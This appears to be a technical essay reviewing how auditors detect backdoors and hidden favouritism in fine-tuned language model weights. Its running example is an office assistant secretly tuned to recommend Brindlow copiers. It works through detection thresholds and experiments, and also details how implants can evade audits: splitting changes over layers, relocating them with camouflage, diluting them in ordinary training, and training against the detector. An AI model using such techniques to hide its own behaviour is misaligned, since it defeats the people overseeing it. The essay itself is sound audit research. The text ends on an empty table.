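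Suppose ordinary training moves each entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The singular values of a square matrix of pure noise range from near zero to about 2s√n, where n is the number of rows and s is the standard deviation of the noise. Here the largest is about 2 × 0.0001 × √4,096 = 0.0128, and it varies by well under 1% from one random matrix to the next.

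If the developer now adds an implant consisting of a single piece σuvᵀ with strength σ = 0.0128 and spreads it evenly, each entry moves by 0.0128 / 4,096, or about 0.000003, which is 3% of the noise. The noise and the implant combine to produce a singular value above the ceiling, so the implant is easier to notice than it would be at the ceiling.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, derive where it appears. Let θ be the implant's strength in units of s√n, which is 0.0064 in this example. Then the largest singular value of the sum is close to

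θ + 1/θ if θ is greater than 1, and 2 otherwise.

The implant has θ = 2, so it appears at 2.5 units, or 0.016. This is 25% above the noise ceiling, so an auditor would see one singular value separate from the rest. The direction paired with that value has a cosine similarity of √(1 − 1/θ²), or 0.87, with the implant's true direction, which is close enough for the auditor to try translating the recovered direction into words.

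Detection fails abruptly as the implant gets weaker. At θ = 1.1, the singular value is less than half a percent above the ceiling, and the similarity has fallen to 0.42. Below θ = 1, where each entry moves by less than about 1.6% of the noise, the top singular value stays at the ceiling and its direction is essentially unrelated to the implant. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, discovered this threshold in a closely related problem, finding structure in samples of data. They showed that below the critical strength, the largest value has the same distribution in the limit as in pure noise, so measuring it more precisely doesn't help. They proved this for complex data and conjectured that real data has the same threshold.

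The sum of squares would be much weaker evidence of an implant on the same matrix. The implant of strength 0.0128 moves the sum by 2.8 standard deviations, while a 1% error in the assumed variance moves it by 29. The same error raises the ceiling on the singular values by only half a percent, so the implant's singular value of 0.016 would still be obvious.

### Splitting the change over layers

A model with 32 layers has 32 matrices of each kind, and a developer could put a piece of the implant in every one. Suppose all 32 have the same noise as in the example and carry equally strong pieces that respond to the same input direction v. An auditor who decomposes each matrix separately will miss the implant unless each piece is stronger than 0.0064. To be detected, the implant would need a total norm above √32 × 0.0064, or about 0.036, which is almost six times the detection threshold for a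 single matrix.

The auditor has to combine the matrices before decomposing them. Below the threshold, each matrix's top direction is unrelated to the implant, so combining the 32 directions afterward doesn't recover it. Baharav, Nicol and colleagues (2025) analyzed both orders in *Stacked SVD or SVD stacked?*, for problems such as merging genetic data from many patients. Stacking M matrices into one tall matrix lowers the strength required in each by a factor of M to the power ¼. For 32 layers, this factor is 2.4, and the threshold for each piece falls to about 0.0027.

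| Where the implant is, and how the auditor looks for it | Total norm at which it starts to show |
|---|---|
| One matrix, by its singular values | 0.0064 |
| 32 matrices, by the singular values of each | 0.036 |
| 32 matrices, by the singular values of the stack | 0.015 |
| 32 matrices, by projection onto the exact direction | 0.0005 |

(The last row requires 5 standard deviations.) Stacking recovers much of the sensitivity the auditor loses when the implant is split across layers, but not all of it, and only if the pieces share an input direction. Every layer reads from the residual stream, so the signal for "the user is buying a copier" may well point in similar directions in neighboring layers, but this isn't guaranteed across all 32. Baharav and colleagues found that when the directions differ a lot, separate decompositions generally work better than stacking. If the implant is stronger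 in some layers than in others, the best weighting of the layers also depends on its strength in each, which the auditor would have to estimate.

Splitting a change across layers also lets each piece be far weaker, which the table doesn't show, because layers add their outputs to the same residual stream. In the most favorable case for the developer, 32 pieces of strength 0.0004 that all push the same way can replace a single piece of strength 0.0128. Their total norm is about 0.0023, well below every singular-value threshold in the table. Splitting therefore hides the change very well from an auditor who doesn't know its direction, but an auditor who does could project onto that direction and would still find the change at about 23 standard deviations.

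### Real updates are not random noise

Ordinary updates aren't really random, because fine-tuned models wouldn't work if they were. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) added random noise to the base version of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The noise was the same size as the update that turns the model into an assistant. It lowered the model's score on a set of grade-school math problems from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, while the real update raised it to 64.5%.

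Altaf compared the singular values of real updates with those of random matrices of the same shape. In a small model trained to follow instructions, the strongest direction held 4.2% of the update's energy (the sum of the squared singular values), compared with 0.6% for noise. The rest was spread across many weak directions, which is why other measures had made such updates look almost random. The pattern held for all 13 pairs of released models that Altaf measured. Each update had tens to hundreds of directions above the ceiling for noise of the same size, so an auditor who flagged every direction above that ceiling would flag many in models with no known implant.

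This would also hide the implant in the 4,096 by 4,096 example. For Qwen3-8B, Altaf found that the average matrix was about four and a half times as concentrated as noise, by a measure that compares total energy with the energy of the strongest direction. If the ordinary update in the example were that concentrated but kept the same total size, its top singular value would be about 0.022. The implant, at around 0.016, would be one of several strong directions, and its strength would not distinguish it from the others.

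Updates from narrow training can be even more lopsided. *Delta-SVD* (2025) measured image generators trained to draw one particular subject. By the same kind of measure, their updates effectively had about 8 directions, out of a possible 570 or so.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's theorem also applies to backgrounds whose singular values are distributed differently, although the threshold changes with the distribution. But it still assumes that the implant's direction is unrelated to the background's, which is doubtful when the same network learned both. Altaf trained copies of one model on different kinds of text and found that the 16 strongest output directions of their updates overlapped four to six times as much as unrelated directions would. The Brindlow examples may therefore strengthen some of the same directions that memo writing does.

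Projection has the same weakness. If the suspected direction happened to match the strongest ordinary direction in the example, the result would be 0.022 / 0.0001, or more than 200 of the assumed standard deviations. An auditor who relied on the random-noise model would be certain they had found an implant, even if there was none.

Training also changes some parts of a model more than others. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) continued training general models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters on mathematics, instructions, code or ordinary text. Some attention heads, the separate units within an attention block, changed a lot whatever the subject, while others changed only for particular subjects. A comparison that used a single standard deviation for the whole model would therefore flag ordinary changes in heads that usually change a lot and miss unusual changes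 in heads that usually change little.

A practical remedy is to replace the bell curve with measurements of control fine-tunes. Khilar (2026) scored every word in the vocabulary by how strongly a weight difference acts on it, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. They became useful only after Khilar compared each word's score with its usual range in several clean models.

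Controls are necessary because an update's shape reveals very little about its cause. When Altaf trained models on Wikipedia articles with the words in random order, which teaches almost nothing beyond word frequencies, the updates were more concentrated than those from any meaningful text. Altaf also compared a released version of OLMo 2 1B with the file published as its base. The two were unrelated (their weights had a similarity of 0.00) because the released model had started from a different checkpoint, yet the difference between them was about as concentrated as a real update. An auditor should therefore check that the suspect model descends from the base before interpreting the difference.

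### Changes smaller than the stored precision

Developers usually release weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only about two or three significant digits. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) notes that the smallest change this format can record grows with the size of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, the next available value is about 0.00012 away. The implant in the matrix example moves each entry by only 0.000003, so rounding might seem to remove it.

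Rounding usually doesn't erase a small change to the weights. Ordinary training has already moved each weight to some point between two available values, so the small extra change makes about one weight in 40 round to the next value. Over thousands of weights, the total effect is roughly the same as before rounding, with some extra noise.

The exception is training that stores the weights in the coarse format after every step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that steps too small to reach the next value are then lost for good, whereas a more precise working copy lets them accumulate. In Altaf's first experiments, which used the coarse format throughout, between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed. But users run the same rounded weights that the auditor examines, so a change that rounding hides from the auditor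 can't make the model favor Brindlow.

### Small changes have to add up

The developer wants an assistant that recommends Brindlow, so the tiny changes must together make it noticeably more likely to do so whenever a user asks about copiers. This requirement is the coherence limit on spreading.

In a layer with 4,096 inputs, each output is a sum of 4,096 products, one for each weight in a row. If the changes to those weights are unrelated to the incoming activation, their effects mostly cancel, and the output shifts by only about √4,096 = 64 times the effect of a typical single change. If every change has the right sign, the output shifts by 4,096 times that effect. A coordinated change therefore has about 64 times the effect of a random change of the same size.

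In the matrix example, suppose the entries of an activation have a typical size of 1, which gives the vector a length of 64. On a question about copiers whose activation points exactly along the implant's input direction v, the implant adds a vector of length 0.0128 × 64 = 0.82, and the random background adds one of length 0.0001 × 64 × 64 = 0.41. The implant is therefore twice as large as the noise in the activation difference, even though it was only 3% of the noise in each weight. On a question about the weather whose activation is related to v only by chance, the implant adds a vector of length about 0.013, which is easy to miss.

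Training pushes toward perfect alignment, though that is the extreme case. According to Yang, Simon and Bernstein's *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023), a weight change multiplies an activation's length by at most the change's largest singular value. A single step of plain gradient descent on one example reaches this maximum for that example, because it changes the weights along the activation the example produced. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) concludes that the wider the layer, the smaller each weight's change can be for the same effect. Alignment is weaker over a full training run. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) measured intermediate alignment that kept changing during training. A real implant would therefore need somewhat larger changes than the ideal calculation suggests.

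The same reasoning extends from one layer to the whole model. When the weights change only a little, the change in any output score is approximately

change in score ≈ g₁Δw₁ + g₂Δw₂ + …

where Δwᵢ is the change in weight i, and gᵢ is how sensitive the score is to that weight on the given prompt. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) uses this approximation and cites experiments that support it for pretrained language models, and *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its account of fine-tuning on it.

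The sum is a projection of the weight difference onto the list of sensitivities. An auditor computes it over every layer at once by running a question about copiers through both models and comparing the scores for "Brindlow". The auditor needs only a suitable question and a name, not the suspected direction in the weights. If the favoritism raises Brindlow's score by 3 on such questions, the terms have to add up to 3 whether the developer has spread them over a million weights or seven billion. The developer can make the sum smaller only by weakening the favoritism.

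Ordinary training contributes to the same sum, so the auditor still needs something to compare the sum with. Suppose that office training raises the scores of most copier makers by about 2 and Brindlow's by 5. The auditor needs to explain the excess of 3, and a control fine-tune could show whether innocent training produces gaps of that size. The favoritism may also appear in the order of a list or in remarks about a rival's running costs. The score of a single word would then understate it, and the auditor would have to compare whole answers.

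Whether the comparison detects the favoritism then depends on the prompts, because in the hospital version of the assistant, the weight changes have to add up to favoritism only when the user mentions working for a hospital.

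## Have spread-out or relocated implants escaped weight comparisons in experiments?

In theory, a developer can split a change among so many layers that an auditor who doesn't know its direction will miss it. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces such changes. Nearly all published experiments use backdoors that cause a fixed misbehavior, not favoritism, and most use small models.

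In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020), Garg and colleagues added backdoors to trained image and text models while keeping every weight close to its original value. But such small changes can still form a pattern that an auditor can find.

### Backdoors that barely affect behavior

Early work on stealthy backdoors dealt mostly with image classifiers. Designers first made triggers that people could not see, and later made the network's internal features for triggered images resemble those for ordinary images. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 12 common attacks, many of them stealthy in one of these two ways. They measured how much each neuron's output changed when they added the trigger to an image. In backdoored networks, the outputs of some neurons changed far more than any did in a clean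 network.

An auditor can't repeat this measurement without the trigger, but some defenses look for such neurons in other ways. Xu and colleagues tried nine defenses that prune neurons or retrain the network. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, each attack failed against at least one defense, meaning that its trigger then worked on fewer than 60% of images. One attack, which warps images too slightly for people to notice, worked on 99% of images before the defenses and on less than 5% after any of the nine.

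Most of these attacks were not designed to hide anything in the parameters. Xu and colleagues built a backdoor that was, and it still worked on more than three quarters of triggered images after each of nine defenses. None of those defenses uses a base model, so these results can't show whether subtracting the base model's weights would have exposed the backdoor.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) includes a comparison between Microsoft's Phi-2 and a version with a backdoor that makes it print a short marker. On eight ordinary prompts, the two models agreed on the most likely next token at every position tested. Their predictions differed thousands of times less than those of two GPT-2 models fine-tuned on the same text with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training). An auditor who compared only these outputs would have found almost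 no difference.

Comparing the weights did expose the backdoor in Phi-2. Tanveer measured how much each row of a matrix had changed and compared it with the other rows. The test flags any row more than 3 standard deviations above the average, and the most extreme row was 226 standard deviations above it. The changed rows were easy to find because the backdoor was concentrated in about 0.0002% of the weights, a few thousand out of 2.78 billion. The same test would be much weaker against a change divided evenly among all rows.

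The test also can't distinguish a backdoor from ordinary training. Tanveer compared two LoRA fine-tunes of Llama 3.2 3B, one trained on poisoned data to become a sleeper agent and the other harmless. The test flagged both, with their most extreme rows at 14.6 and 14.1 standard deviations above average. The office assistant's developer would presumably also add the favoritism through training data, so this pair is a better guide to the Brindlow case than the altered Phi-2.

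### Finding a trigger word in the weights

Khilar asked more specifically whether an auditor can work out a backdoor's trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The test models answered questions about capital cities. Users often suggested a wrong answer, and the models normally corrected them. If the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the model agreed with the user instead. The training data also included decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which came with honest answers, so that a method could not succeed just by noticing an unusual prefix.

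Khilar's method assumes that if a model has learned to respond to a particular word, training must have changed the matrices that read that word. For each token in the vocabulary, the auditor runs the base model on a few neutral openings, such as "In the year", followed by the token. This gives the average activation, x, with which the token arrives at each layer. The auditor then multiplies x by the weight difference and measures the length of the result:

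salience of a token = average of ‖ΔW·x‖

The average covers the matrices through which the token's activation enters an attention or feed-forward block, which Khilar calls a site. A large salience means that fine-tuning greatly changed what the block computes when it receives that token. The vocabulary serves as a set of about 50,000 candidate input directions, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the implant forming a strong singular direction of its own.

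The method depends on using the activations that reach each layer. It found a correct word in all 12 development models with these measured activations, but in only 8 when Khilar used each token's initial vector at every layer instead.

Raw salience is still almost useless, because every fine-tune of a base model tends to amplify the same directions. This is why the scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes each token's salience for the differences between pairs of clean fine-tunes, and standardizes the suspect's score:

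z = (salience in the suspect − average salience in clean pairs) / standard deviation in clean pairs

Suppose the token "the" has a salience of 9 in the suspect, and an average of 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4 in the clean pairs. Its standardized score, z, is then 0.5. The token "ledger" has a salience of 3 in the suspect, but its clean average is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.25, so its z is 8. Standardizing therefore moves "ledger" ahead of "the". In a direct comparison on three backdoored models, the standardized scores identified the trigger in all three, while the raw scores identified it in none.

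The method keeps each token's highest z across all the sites it reads, then returns the highest-scoring token made up of at least three letters. Khilar fixed this procedure in writing before running the main test, which used ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 medium. In all 14 cases, the method returned one of the trigger's own tokens, such as "ledger" for the trigger "Quartz ledger:".

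The clean models don't need to share the suspect's task, so the auditor of the office assistant could use a handful of ordinary fine-tunes of the same base without guessing what the developer's training data looked like. Differences in training settings matter more. When Khilar used the highest score as an alarm for backdoors in general, it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every weight difference to a typical size before comparing them removed both false alarms, and the alarm still caught every backdoor in that test.

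On the hospital version of the assistant, the method might return "hospital". The auditor would then know which purchasing questions to ask, but not what the assistant does for hospitals or who benefits. However, Khilar's triggers were odd two-word phrases, and the statistic works least well on common words. Ordinary office training might also change how the model processes "hospital". In the always-on version, the closest thing to a trigger is the whole subject of buying equipment, and Khilar tested nothing like that.

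### When the change lies somewhere else

Khilar's method reads only some layers, so a developer who knows this could put the implant in others. When the implant avoided some of the layers that the method reads, the method still returned a trigger token in 12 of 14 models. When the avoided layers also contained harmless changes as camouflage, it did so in 10 of 12. The evidence had moved with the implant, but only to other layers that the method reads. All the misses involved one trigger phrase, which the method had recovered easily when nobody tried to hide it.

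The method reads only some layers, and it failed on all 16 models in which camouflage filled those layers and the implant lay entirely outside them. Moving the implant that far sometimes damaged it. The backdoor stopped working in four of eight models with one kind of camouflage, but in none of eight with another, so an auditor can't count on relocation to disable the implant.

Reading more layers didn't solve the problem. On one of the 16 models, the method found the trigger when Khilar limited the scan to the right few layers but missed it when the scan covered all the others as well. Some sites produce extreme scores even in clean models, so a meaningless word from a noisy site can outrank the trigger. Correcting each site for its usual noise reduced the recovery of undisguised triggers from eight of eight to three of eight. The sites where clean models vary most also tend to contain the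 trigger's signal, so the correction removed the signal along with the noise.

The second kind of failure came from training that targeted the statistic itself. Khilar tried this with two triggers at four strengths, and the method failed to rank the trigger first overall in any of the eight models. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models answered ordinary questions as accurately as before. But in every model, a trigger token still ranked first at one or more individual sites, so the training had not removed the evidence. An auditor could take the top candidate from each site, about ten words instead of one, and try them all in conversation. Khilar has not measured how often such a list would make a clean model look suspicious.

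Finding the correct trigger doesn't show that the backdoor works. In one model, camouflage had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still returned its trigger. In another, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their base values. The statistic therefore detects a by-product of training on the trigger, not the mechanism that produces the behavior. An auditor can still use it to decide what to test, but removing the by-product would not make the model safe.

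These results come from one artificial task and from models of at most about 0.5 billion parameters. Most of the tests against disguise used only one or two training runs per trigger. The trigger appeared in one of every eight training prompts, so the models had many chances to learn it. The experiments still show that moving an implant can defeat a particular reading rule while leaving evidence that a slightly different rule would detect.

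### How much the strongest directions contain

Singular value decomposition helps an auditor only if the implant is among the directions the auditor keeps. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested the extreme case of keeping only one direction, replacing each weight difference in the AuditBench models with its strongest component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. If the implant dominates that component, the hidden behavior should show more clearly without the rest of the fine-tuning.

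The results depended on how the models had learned their behaviors. Truncation did substantially better than earlier methods on models trained on synthetic documents, which are invented texts that describe the behavior. It did little better than the baseline on models trained on transcripts of conversations that demonstrate the behavior. The weaker result is more relevant here, because the developer of the office assistant would most naturally use example conversations about buying copiers. In the same paper, a method that amplifies differences between the two models' next-token scores performed about as well as truncation.

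The main backdoor in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) made a coding model send web requests to the wrong address, such as billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test. In three fully fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, the 16 strongest directions of the weight change in a typical feed-forward matrix held only 15% to 19% of the squared change. A table of words based on the strongest directions showed both the old address ending and its replacement in only 10 of 17 backdoored development models.

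Bulut therefore added a second table that uses the whole change in the last feed-forward block. A script feeds the block each token from a set of example answers and lists the output tokens that fine-tuning promotes most. In one backdoored model, the input "test" strongly promoted "invalid", which did not happen in any of 22 clean fine-tunes. Like Khilar's method, this one uses known inputs instead of searching for strong directions. It suits a spread-out change better because the auditor measures the combined effect of all the block's weights on a relevant input.

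A language model then read a one-page summary containing both tables, along with a brief describing what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, correctly describing the wrong address in all 40, and seven of 320 clean models. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, it flagged none of the 47, but it still flagged 41 when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows. Its verdicts therefore depended on the rows showing the redirect, not on some general oddity of backdoored models.

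The brief also made a large difference: when it permitted the redirect, the language model flagged only one of the 47. For the office assistant, an auditor could use the developer's product description as the brief, and a preference for Brindlow would count as suspicious only if the description didn't mention it. This would help the auditor judge whether a change is legitimate, provided the description is honest.

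Finer changes were harder to find. Bulut's reviewer caught 11 of 16 backdoors that used a look-alike address and none of 12 that altered a single character. A preference that shows up only in the order of a list may be even harder to find. It also isn't clear that a language model was needed. A simple script that looked for suspicious rows on the same page averaged 89% accuracy across cases that did and didn't deserve a flag, compared with 93% for the language model, a difference that was not statistically significant.

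The reviewer flagged none of the 48 backdoors in LoRA models, even though the low rank of a LoRA update should make the decomposition easier to read. A low-rank update can still mix the implant with everything else the model learned. When Bulut instead gave the reviewer a list of tokens that had become more likely on six ordinary coding tasks, it flagged 41 of the 48 LoRA backdoors and 46 of the 47 in fully fine-tuned models. This didn't require knowing the trigger, because the backdoor had slightly changed the models' predictions even when the trigger was absent.

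The summary page also solves a practical problem, because giving a language model the weights directly becomes too expensive beyond a few million parameters. *Weight Oracles* (2026) did this with very small networks, and the model detected 94% of backdoored networks but also flagged 20% of clean ones. A well-matched control can matter more than the sophistication of whoever reads the weights. In an earlier experiment of Bulut's, a language model with access to the weights and its own analysis code picked the backdoored model in all 17 pairs of one clean and one backdoored fine-tune, but it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when it judged models one at a time.

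### What happens as models grow

Most of these successes involve models far smaller than a commercial assistant. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) ran the same weight tests on models of two sizes. The models were LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen 2.5 that classify prompts as malicious or benign, and the poisoned ones labeled any prompt containing a trigger phrase as benign.

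For each of the 196 matrices with a LoRA update, Lelle measured the size of the update, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and calculated how much these sizes varied across the model. Among models with 1.5 billion parameters, all 30 poisoned ones showed more variation than any of the four clean ones. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was therefore 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. Poisoning made the updates to the feed-forward matrices 2% to 3% larger on average. Tests for one or a few dominant singular directions did only slightly better than chance.

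A measure of size might seem too fragile for this, since a 1% error in the assumed noise can look like an implant. It worked because Lelle's clean and poisoned models shared the same training recipe, so the clean ones showed very precisely how large an ordinary update should be. At 7 billion parameters, the same measure nearly failed:

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
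| Average shift due to poisoning (millionths) | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean models (millionths) | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.645 |

The shift due to poisoning had shrunk to about a quarter of the ordinary variation among clean models. Most of that variation came from the random seed, which affected the updates more than the number of poisoned examples did. The best of the 19 measures Lelle tried had an AUC of 0.697 and caught only 9 of 19 poisoned models when the threshold allowed no false alarms. Using more clean models would give a more accurate estimate of the variation but would not reduce it.

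Even at the smaller size, the right threshold depended on the LoRA rank. Lelle's threshold, set for updates of rank 16, missed all three poisoned models of rank 8 and flagged all three clean models of rank 32. On Llama 3.2 1B, the original measure failed, but several others separated three poisoned models from three clean ones. This is weak evidence, because Lelle checked many measures and each had a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all three poisoned models above the clean ones by luck.

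By comparison, a test that runs the models worked well. Lelle put various phrases before malicious prompts and checked whether any of them made a model change its answer. A threshold chosen on models with 1.5 billion parameters also identified every poisoned model in a small test at 7 billion. But that test included phrases similar to the trigger. Without such phrases, some of the weaker backdoors in the smaller models went undetected.

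Two sizes of one model family are too few to establish a general rule, but a much larger program produced similar findings. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, ran a multi-year program to detect backdoors in image, text and game-playing models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concluded that weight analysis works best on small models for which the auditor has reference models, and becomes much less effective on large ones. Methods that search for a trigger by running the model did better as models grew, but required far more computation.

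Their explanation resembles the argument that small changes must add up. A small network has so few weights that each must change noticeably to produce a backdoor, while a large one can get the same effect from many slight changes. In one comparison with the same data and type of trigger, detection got worse as the networks grew. But Reese and colleagues point out that the networks also differed in design, and that larger networks give a detector more features to learn from, so it needs more example models. The decline could partly reflect detectors trained on too few examples. They also suggest that attackers might in future spread a backdoor across layers, which this comparison did not test separately.

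To test whether a reference model helps, one team in the report also trained detectors on the weights of clean and backdoored models, with and without first subtracting a reference model's weights. Subtraction raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 for models that answer questions, and from 0.90 to 0.96 for one set of models that locate objects in images. On another set of object-locating models, the detector was close to guessing either way, at 0.52 with subtraction and 0.55 without. Another detector reached 0.93 on that set, so the backdoors were detectable, but the team's weight features did not capture them.

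Researchers trained the TrojAI detectors on models they knew to be clean or backdoored. An auditor of the office assistant would have no such collection of biased purchasing assistants. They could make one by training copies of the base model to favor various companies, but Lelle's results suggest that at 7 billion parameters, differences between random seeds might still hide the pattern.

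## Does a large ordinary update cover an implant trained along with it?

When the developer bundles the Brindlow examples with ordinary office training, the auditor's measurements reflect both. Two experiments in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* seem to conflict on how well this hides an implant. Mixing a small amount of unrelated text into the training data removed much of the trace that the Activation Difference Lens detects, but the trace remained when the comparison also included all the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

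### Mixing unrelated text into the training

In the first experiment, the researchers trained three small models on 40,000 synthetic documents that teach false facts, on subjects such as cake baking, abortion in Kansas and an FDA approval. They mixed in varying amounts of web text, from none up to 80,000 samples, but kept the number of false-fact documents the same.

Adding one part web text to ten parts implant documents weakened the trace substantially, although the documents still made up 91% of the training data. With equal parts, no agent using the lens averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad subject. With twice as much web text as documents, steering a model along its activation difference produced text hardly closer to the training documents than the model's normal answers were.

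The researchers also scored how firmly each model had absorbed the false facts. Adding web text lowered this score too, by an amount that varied between models.

| Model | The trace | Learning of the false facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Gone at one part web text to ten | Clearly weaker |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Shrank steadily, but a few telling words always remained | Slightly weaker |
| Gemma 3 1B | Shrank steadily | Slightly weaker |

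The Llama result is hard to interpret, because a model that has learned less also contains less to detect. Training on fewer false-fact documents likewise reduced the trace and weakened the belief. Qwen and Gemma are better evidence that ordinary data can cover an implant, since their traces shrank a lot while their learning suffered much less. But the experiment examined only one kind of trace, and the researchers say they cannot be sure that mixing in ordinary data leaves no others.

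### Training the implant last

Developers often release a model in two versions, a raw one that only continues text and a chat version trained further to answer questions. The researchers normally implanted false facts in the chat version and compared the result with the original chat version. In the second experiment, they compared the implanted model with the raw version instead. This difference was much larger because it included all the chat training as well as the implant.

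The test covered five sets of false facts on each of two models. The trace was somewhat fainter in the comparison with the raw version, but the agents' grades did not differ significantly between the two comparisons. So a large ordinary update before the implant did not hide it, although training on a modest amount of ordinary text alongside the implant did.

Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. For any passage, layer and token, the activations satisfy

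suspect − raw = (suspect − chat) + (chat − raw)

and the same is true of their averages over 10,000 passages. The first bracket is what the implant added, and the second is what chat training added. Because chat training covers so many subjects, it leaves little in the average that the lens can turn into meaningful words. Adding the second bracket therefore blurs the word lists without replacing them.

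Overfitting may explain why the first bracket is so much smaller after mixed training. On the researchers' account, the trace is a constant push toward the subject of the training, which helps only if all the training documents share that subject. The push was smaller in the models from the mixing experiment than in the original models, and removing it did less damage to the models' predictions of their own training documents.

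A toy calculation suggests that the models did more than settle on a weaker push. Let b be the strength of a constant push toward cake. Suppose the model predicts cake documents best at b = 1 and web text best at b = 0, and that its error grows with the square of the distance from the best value. If a share p of the training text is about cake, the average error is

p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b²

which is lowest at b = p. One part web text to ten would then reduce the push only from 1 to 0.91, and equal parts would reduce it to 0.5. But the measured trace fell sharply at the first step, and in Llama it disappeared.

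The comparison is rough because the word lists may deteriorate faster than the push itself. A likely reason for the gap is that a model doesn't have to apply the same push everywhere. If the training data includes some web text, the model can do well on both kinds of text by learning to recognize cake documents and favoring cake only there. Training rewards this distinction even with only a few thousand counterexamples. The implant would then still work on its own subject, but an auditor who looked only at unrelated text would see little of it.

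When the implant comes last, the final stage of training has no other text to penalize a constant push, even though the model saw plenty of it earlier. The researchers compare this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier learning when they train on something new.

This result concerns activations averaged over web text. It may not extend to the singular directions of the weight difference, because Altaf found in released models that ordinary training leaves strong directions there. An auditor who ranked directions by strength could find that most of the top ones came from chat training, even if the activation lens still worked. An auditor who can get both the raw and chat versions should therefore subtract the chat version, which removes the chat training from both the activation and weight comparisons.

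### Ordinary training with a theme of its own

Developers would not usually mix an implant's training data with random web text. A developer who wants an office assistant would train it mostly on office work, so nearly all the training examples would share a vocabulary and a businesslike tone. If the overfitting account is right, this training might well produce a constant push toward what the examples have in common. The lens would then return words like "budget" and "agenda", which the auditor expects from an office assistant, and "Brindlow" would be missing because most examples never mention it.

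The researchers found some evidence for such a middle case in models that combine images and text, which other researchers had adapted to particular professional domains. The traces in these models were weaker than in the narrowly trained ones but still partly readable. An office assistant would probably fall in this range too. An auditor who found a readable trace would then learn only that the developer had trained the model for office work.

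The ordinary training might also contain innocent material about the favored entity, such as Brindlow's printer manuals. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't cover this case. They expect a model openly trained to talk about whales to produce much the same word lists as one with a hidden whale backdoor, so the auditor of the office assistant would have to look for words of praise or unequal treatment of competitors.

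### Small changes in output scores survive mixing better

Kocher and colleagues repeated the mixing test with Diff Mining, which counts the words whose scores rise most often in the suspect model. The mixtures again ranged from no web text to twice as much web text as false-fact documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining listed more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens did, and an agent using its lists described the training more accurately.

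They attribute the advantage to small rises in the scores of very unlikely words, which the activation lens misses. Such rises are also a problem for methods that amplify the difference between two models while one of them writes. If the relevant words are still very unlikely after the rise, the auditor may have to amplify the difference so much that the text stops making sense before those words appear.

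The way language models are trained may explain why mixing leaves these small rises in place. Suppose again that the Brindlow examples raise the chance of "Brindlow" in a passage about the weather from one in a million to 20 in a million. Every other word, including the correct one, then loses about 0.002% of its probability. The training error on that token is the negative logarithm of the correct word's probability, so it rises by about 0.00002. A typical error per token is 2 or 3, so training on web text puts almost no pressure on the model to undo the change. A push strong enough to dominate the average activation probably affects many more predictions and raises the error more.

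This is encouraging for the auditor, because Diff Mining needs no more access than the lens and is easier to run. But false-fact documents still made up a third of the training data in the most diluted mixture. They were also long texts on a single subject, so each gave training many chances to make the same words more likely. By contrast, an example in which the assistant recommends a copier might mention Brindlow two or three times and otherwise read like any other purchasing advice.

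### Comparing a suspect with a model trained the same way

An auditor can also test whether the suspect model has moved further from its base than ordinary training would explain, without trying to interpret the difference. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tried this on backdoored versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models act as software assistants that run commands on the user's computer. Once the date in the prompt reaches 2026, they also send the user's credentials to an outside address without mentioning it.

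Half of the training conversations were ordinary, and the other half were copies with the later date and the extra command. For each size, the researchers trained a clean model the same way on the ordinary half alone. They then measured how far the clean and backdoored models had each moved from the base model.

The researchers compared weights using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It is the largest difference, across all possible cutoffs, between the fraction of weights below the cutoff in one matrix and the fraction below it in the other. A value of 0.0067 means the fractions never differ by more than 0.67 percentage points. The researchers calculated this for many matrices and kept the largest value for each model. For the activations, they ran 500 prompts without the trigger and measured how far the distribution of activations at the last token had shifted from the base model's.

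| How far the backdoored model drifted, relative to the clean one | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
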